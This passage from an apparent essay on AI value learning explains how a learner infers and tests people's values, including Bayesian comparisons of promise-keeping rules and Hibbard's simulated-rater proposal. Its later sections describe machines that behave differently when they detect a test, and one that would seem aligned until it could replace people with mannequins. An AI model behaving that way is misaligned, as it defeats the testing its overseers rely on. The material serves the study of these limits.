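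The learner can now predict Miriam's attitude to a choice it has never seen her make. Suppose the nuisance of wearing a mask takes away 1 point, and she thinks a mask would cut her risk from 10% to 5%. The mask's value is at least 0.05 × 33 − 1, or about 0.7, so she should want it. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to want the mask or the vaccine. A learner that recorded only "Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding" could make neither prediction.

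This is a good reply to some fears about generalisation. People have never experienced most possible catastrophes, but a catastrophe would harm so many things they value that a learner could easily predict their attitude to it. The method might also have helped with Hibbard's recogniser. If people value smiles mainly as signs that somebody is happy, an animatronic smile doesn't have that value. But the learner would have to know that people value smiles for this reason.

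The method is much weaker for values that do not depend on one another. A student might refuse juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach, even though she accepts that it is safe. The juice would not affect her health, so a learner that had inferred only her concern for health would wrongly predict that she would not mind. It could add her disgust as a separate value *r*(*o*), but it could not have inferred this disgust from her concern for health. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are not irreducibly complex. His examples support this for values that serve other values, but the basic values could still be numerous and unrelated.

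Inconsistent values cause a further problem. No consistent set of numbers *V* can describe someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The smoker from an earlier section gives the same harm a different weight depending on how close the cigarette is, so the learner infers different values for smoking at different times. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do about a value based on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because he thinks it is nearly harmless.

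### Testing on held-out choices

The simplest way to test any of these inferences is to hold back some choices, fit the rules to the rest, and see how well the rules predict the held-back choices. As in the tank parable, learned rules can pass this test and still fail elsewhere, because the held-back choices came from the same source as those used to fit the rules.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test. They fitted models to one group of people, then used them to predict the sure sum of money that people in another group would consider as good as a gamble. The table shows the error on the new group, divided by the smallest error that any method achieved when fitted to that group directly. A score of 1 would be ideal.

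| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest, a flexible machine-learning method | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Flexible methods did slightly better on held-out choices from the same group, so an ordinary test would have favoured them even though they sometimes failed badly elsewhere. But when all the groups faced the same gambles, the flexible methods transferred about as well as the others. They seem to have had more trouble with new gambles than with new people. Tests of a value learner should therefore include whole kinds of situation that are missing from its training data.

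This is some evidence that compact, structured models generalise better, though Andrews and colleagues tested only predictions of choices.

### Testing where the rules disagree

It is more efficient to test the leading rules in situations where their predictions differ. Suppose that, of the 200 promises from the section on scoring rules, every promise that could have been kept without hurting anyone was in writing, and every other promise was spoken. The rules "keep promises unless someone would be hurt" and "keep written promises" then make the same prediction in all 200 cases, so both are wrong in the same 6.

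The rule about harm takes 45 bits and the rule about writing takes 30, at 10 bits a word. The 15-bit difference gives odds of about 33,000 to one in favour of the rule about writing. Another thousand promises of the same two kinds would leave those odds unchanged.

Suppose the person has made a written promise that would hurt someone. The rule about harm predicts that the person will break the promise, and the rule about writing predicts that they will keep it. By Rissanen's method of counting exceptions, each rule has a (6 + 1)/(200 + 2), or 3.5%, chance of being wrong about the next case. Breaking the promise is therefore about 28 times as likely under the rule about harm as under the rule about writing. One such case isn't enough to overturn the prior in favour of the rule about writing, but four are.

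The learner should also check whether the answer depends on its other assumptions. In the second row of the table, the language has a shorter word for harm, which reduces that rule to 28 bits. In the third, the person acts against either rule 20% of the time when a written promise would hurt someone.

| Assumptions | Odds before the new cases | After one broken promise | After four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
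| Original language, 3.5% errors | 33,000 to 1 for writing | 1,200 to 1 for writing | 18 to 1 for harm |
| Shorter word for harm, 3.5% errors | 4 to 1 for harm | 111 to 1 for harm | 2.4 million to 1 for harm |
| Original language, 20% errors | 33,000 to 1 for writing | 8,200 to 1 for writing | 128 to 1 for writing |

Before the new cases are added, changing the language reverses the conclusion, which shows that the data have not settled the question. After four broken promises the two languages agree, but the higher error rate still gives a different answer. It would take eight broken promises to reverse the odds in the third row. Until then, the learner has good reason to ask someone before acting on either rule.

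### Asking about the predicted judgement

The broken promises show what the person does, but they might all be lapses. The learner could describe a written promise that would hurt someone if kept, and ask whether breaking it would be right. It should ask before revealing its prediction, so that the person doesn't invent reasons for agreeing. An answer that contradicts the prediction is especially useful, because it may reveal a missing feature, such as whether the other person would agree to cancel the promise.

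People can answer only a limited number of questions, so Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, suggests asking simulated people instead. A first system would observe people and build a model of each one without acting in the world. A second system would then show each simulated person possible futures and ask for a rating from 0 to 1. The ratings would always come from people as they were at the start, even when the future included changes to their values, so the machine would gain nothing by making real people easier to satisfy, the error that Hibbard had conceded.

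This would allow far more questions, but the answers would not be independent evidence. If the model of a person has wrongly learned that she cares about writing and not about harm, the simulated person will give the wrong rating too. Someone would have to ask the real person a sample of the same questions, preferably ones on which different models of her disagree.

### Faults that no behavioural test can reveal

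A test can separate two rules only if they predict different behaviour in some situation that people can observe or stage. The planner-reward pairs from the section on explanations always predict the same behaviour, so no choice can separate them. Asking people helps only if the learner makes a further assumption about what their answers mean, and it fails if the people who judge the answers share a mistake. For example, they may all approve a rule that leaves out an important feature because none of them realises that it matters.

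Other rules differ only in situations that nobody can safely create. In his 2003 objection, Yudkowsky remarked that Hibbard's machine would appear to work until it was physically able to replace people with mannequins. Until then, making real people happy might be its best way to find smiling faces. A test could offer it a simulated chance to build mannequins, but the result would be informative only if the machine treated the simulation as real.

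Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers machines that may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. He proves that, under his assumptions, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that a machine is one of those that would pass, and some of these would behave badly elsewhere. Such tests can still expose faults, and he does not regard them as useless. But even without intending to deceive, a machine that had learned to go to the corner could pass every test in which the cheese was there.

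Some researchers hope to find such faults by examining the machine's internal activity. In an online essay, Sotala proposes recording a person's brain activity and a machine's internal activity for the same concepts, then testing whether one set of patterns can be translated into the other. In an experiment he describes, researchers trained a program on the brain activity of all but one participant as they read the names of tools and dwellings. The program could then tell from the remaining participant's brain activity whether that person was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling. This worked for 8 of the 12 participants, which suggests that people with similar backgrounds represent these concepts in partly similar ways.

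A comparison like this might show that a machine's concept of happiness was really a concept of smiling faces, even if its behaviour had never revealed the difference. But tools and dwellings are much simpler than happiness, and different people may represent happiness differently. A close match also wouldn't show whether the machine used that concept when it chose what to do.
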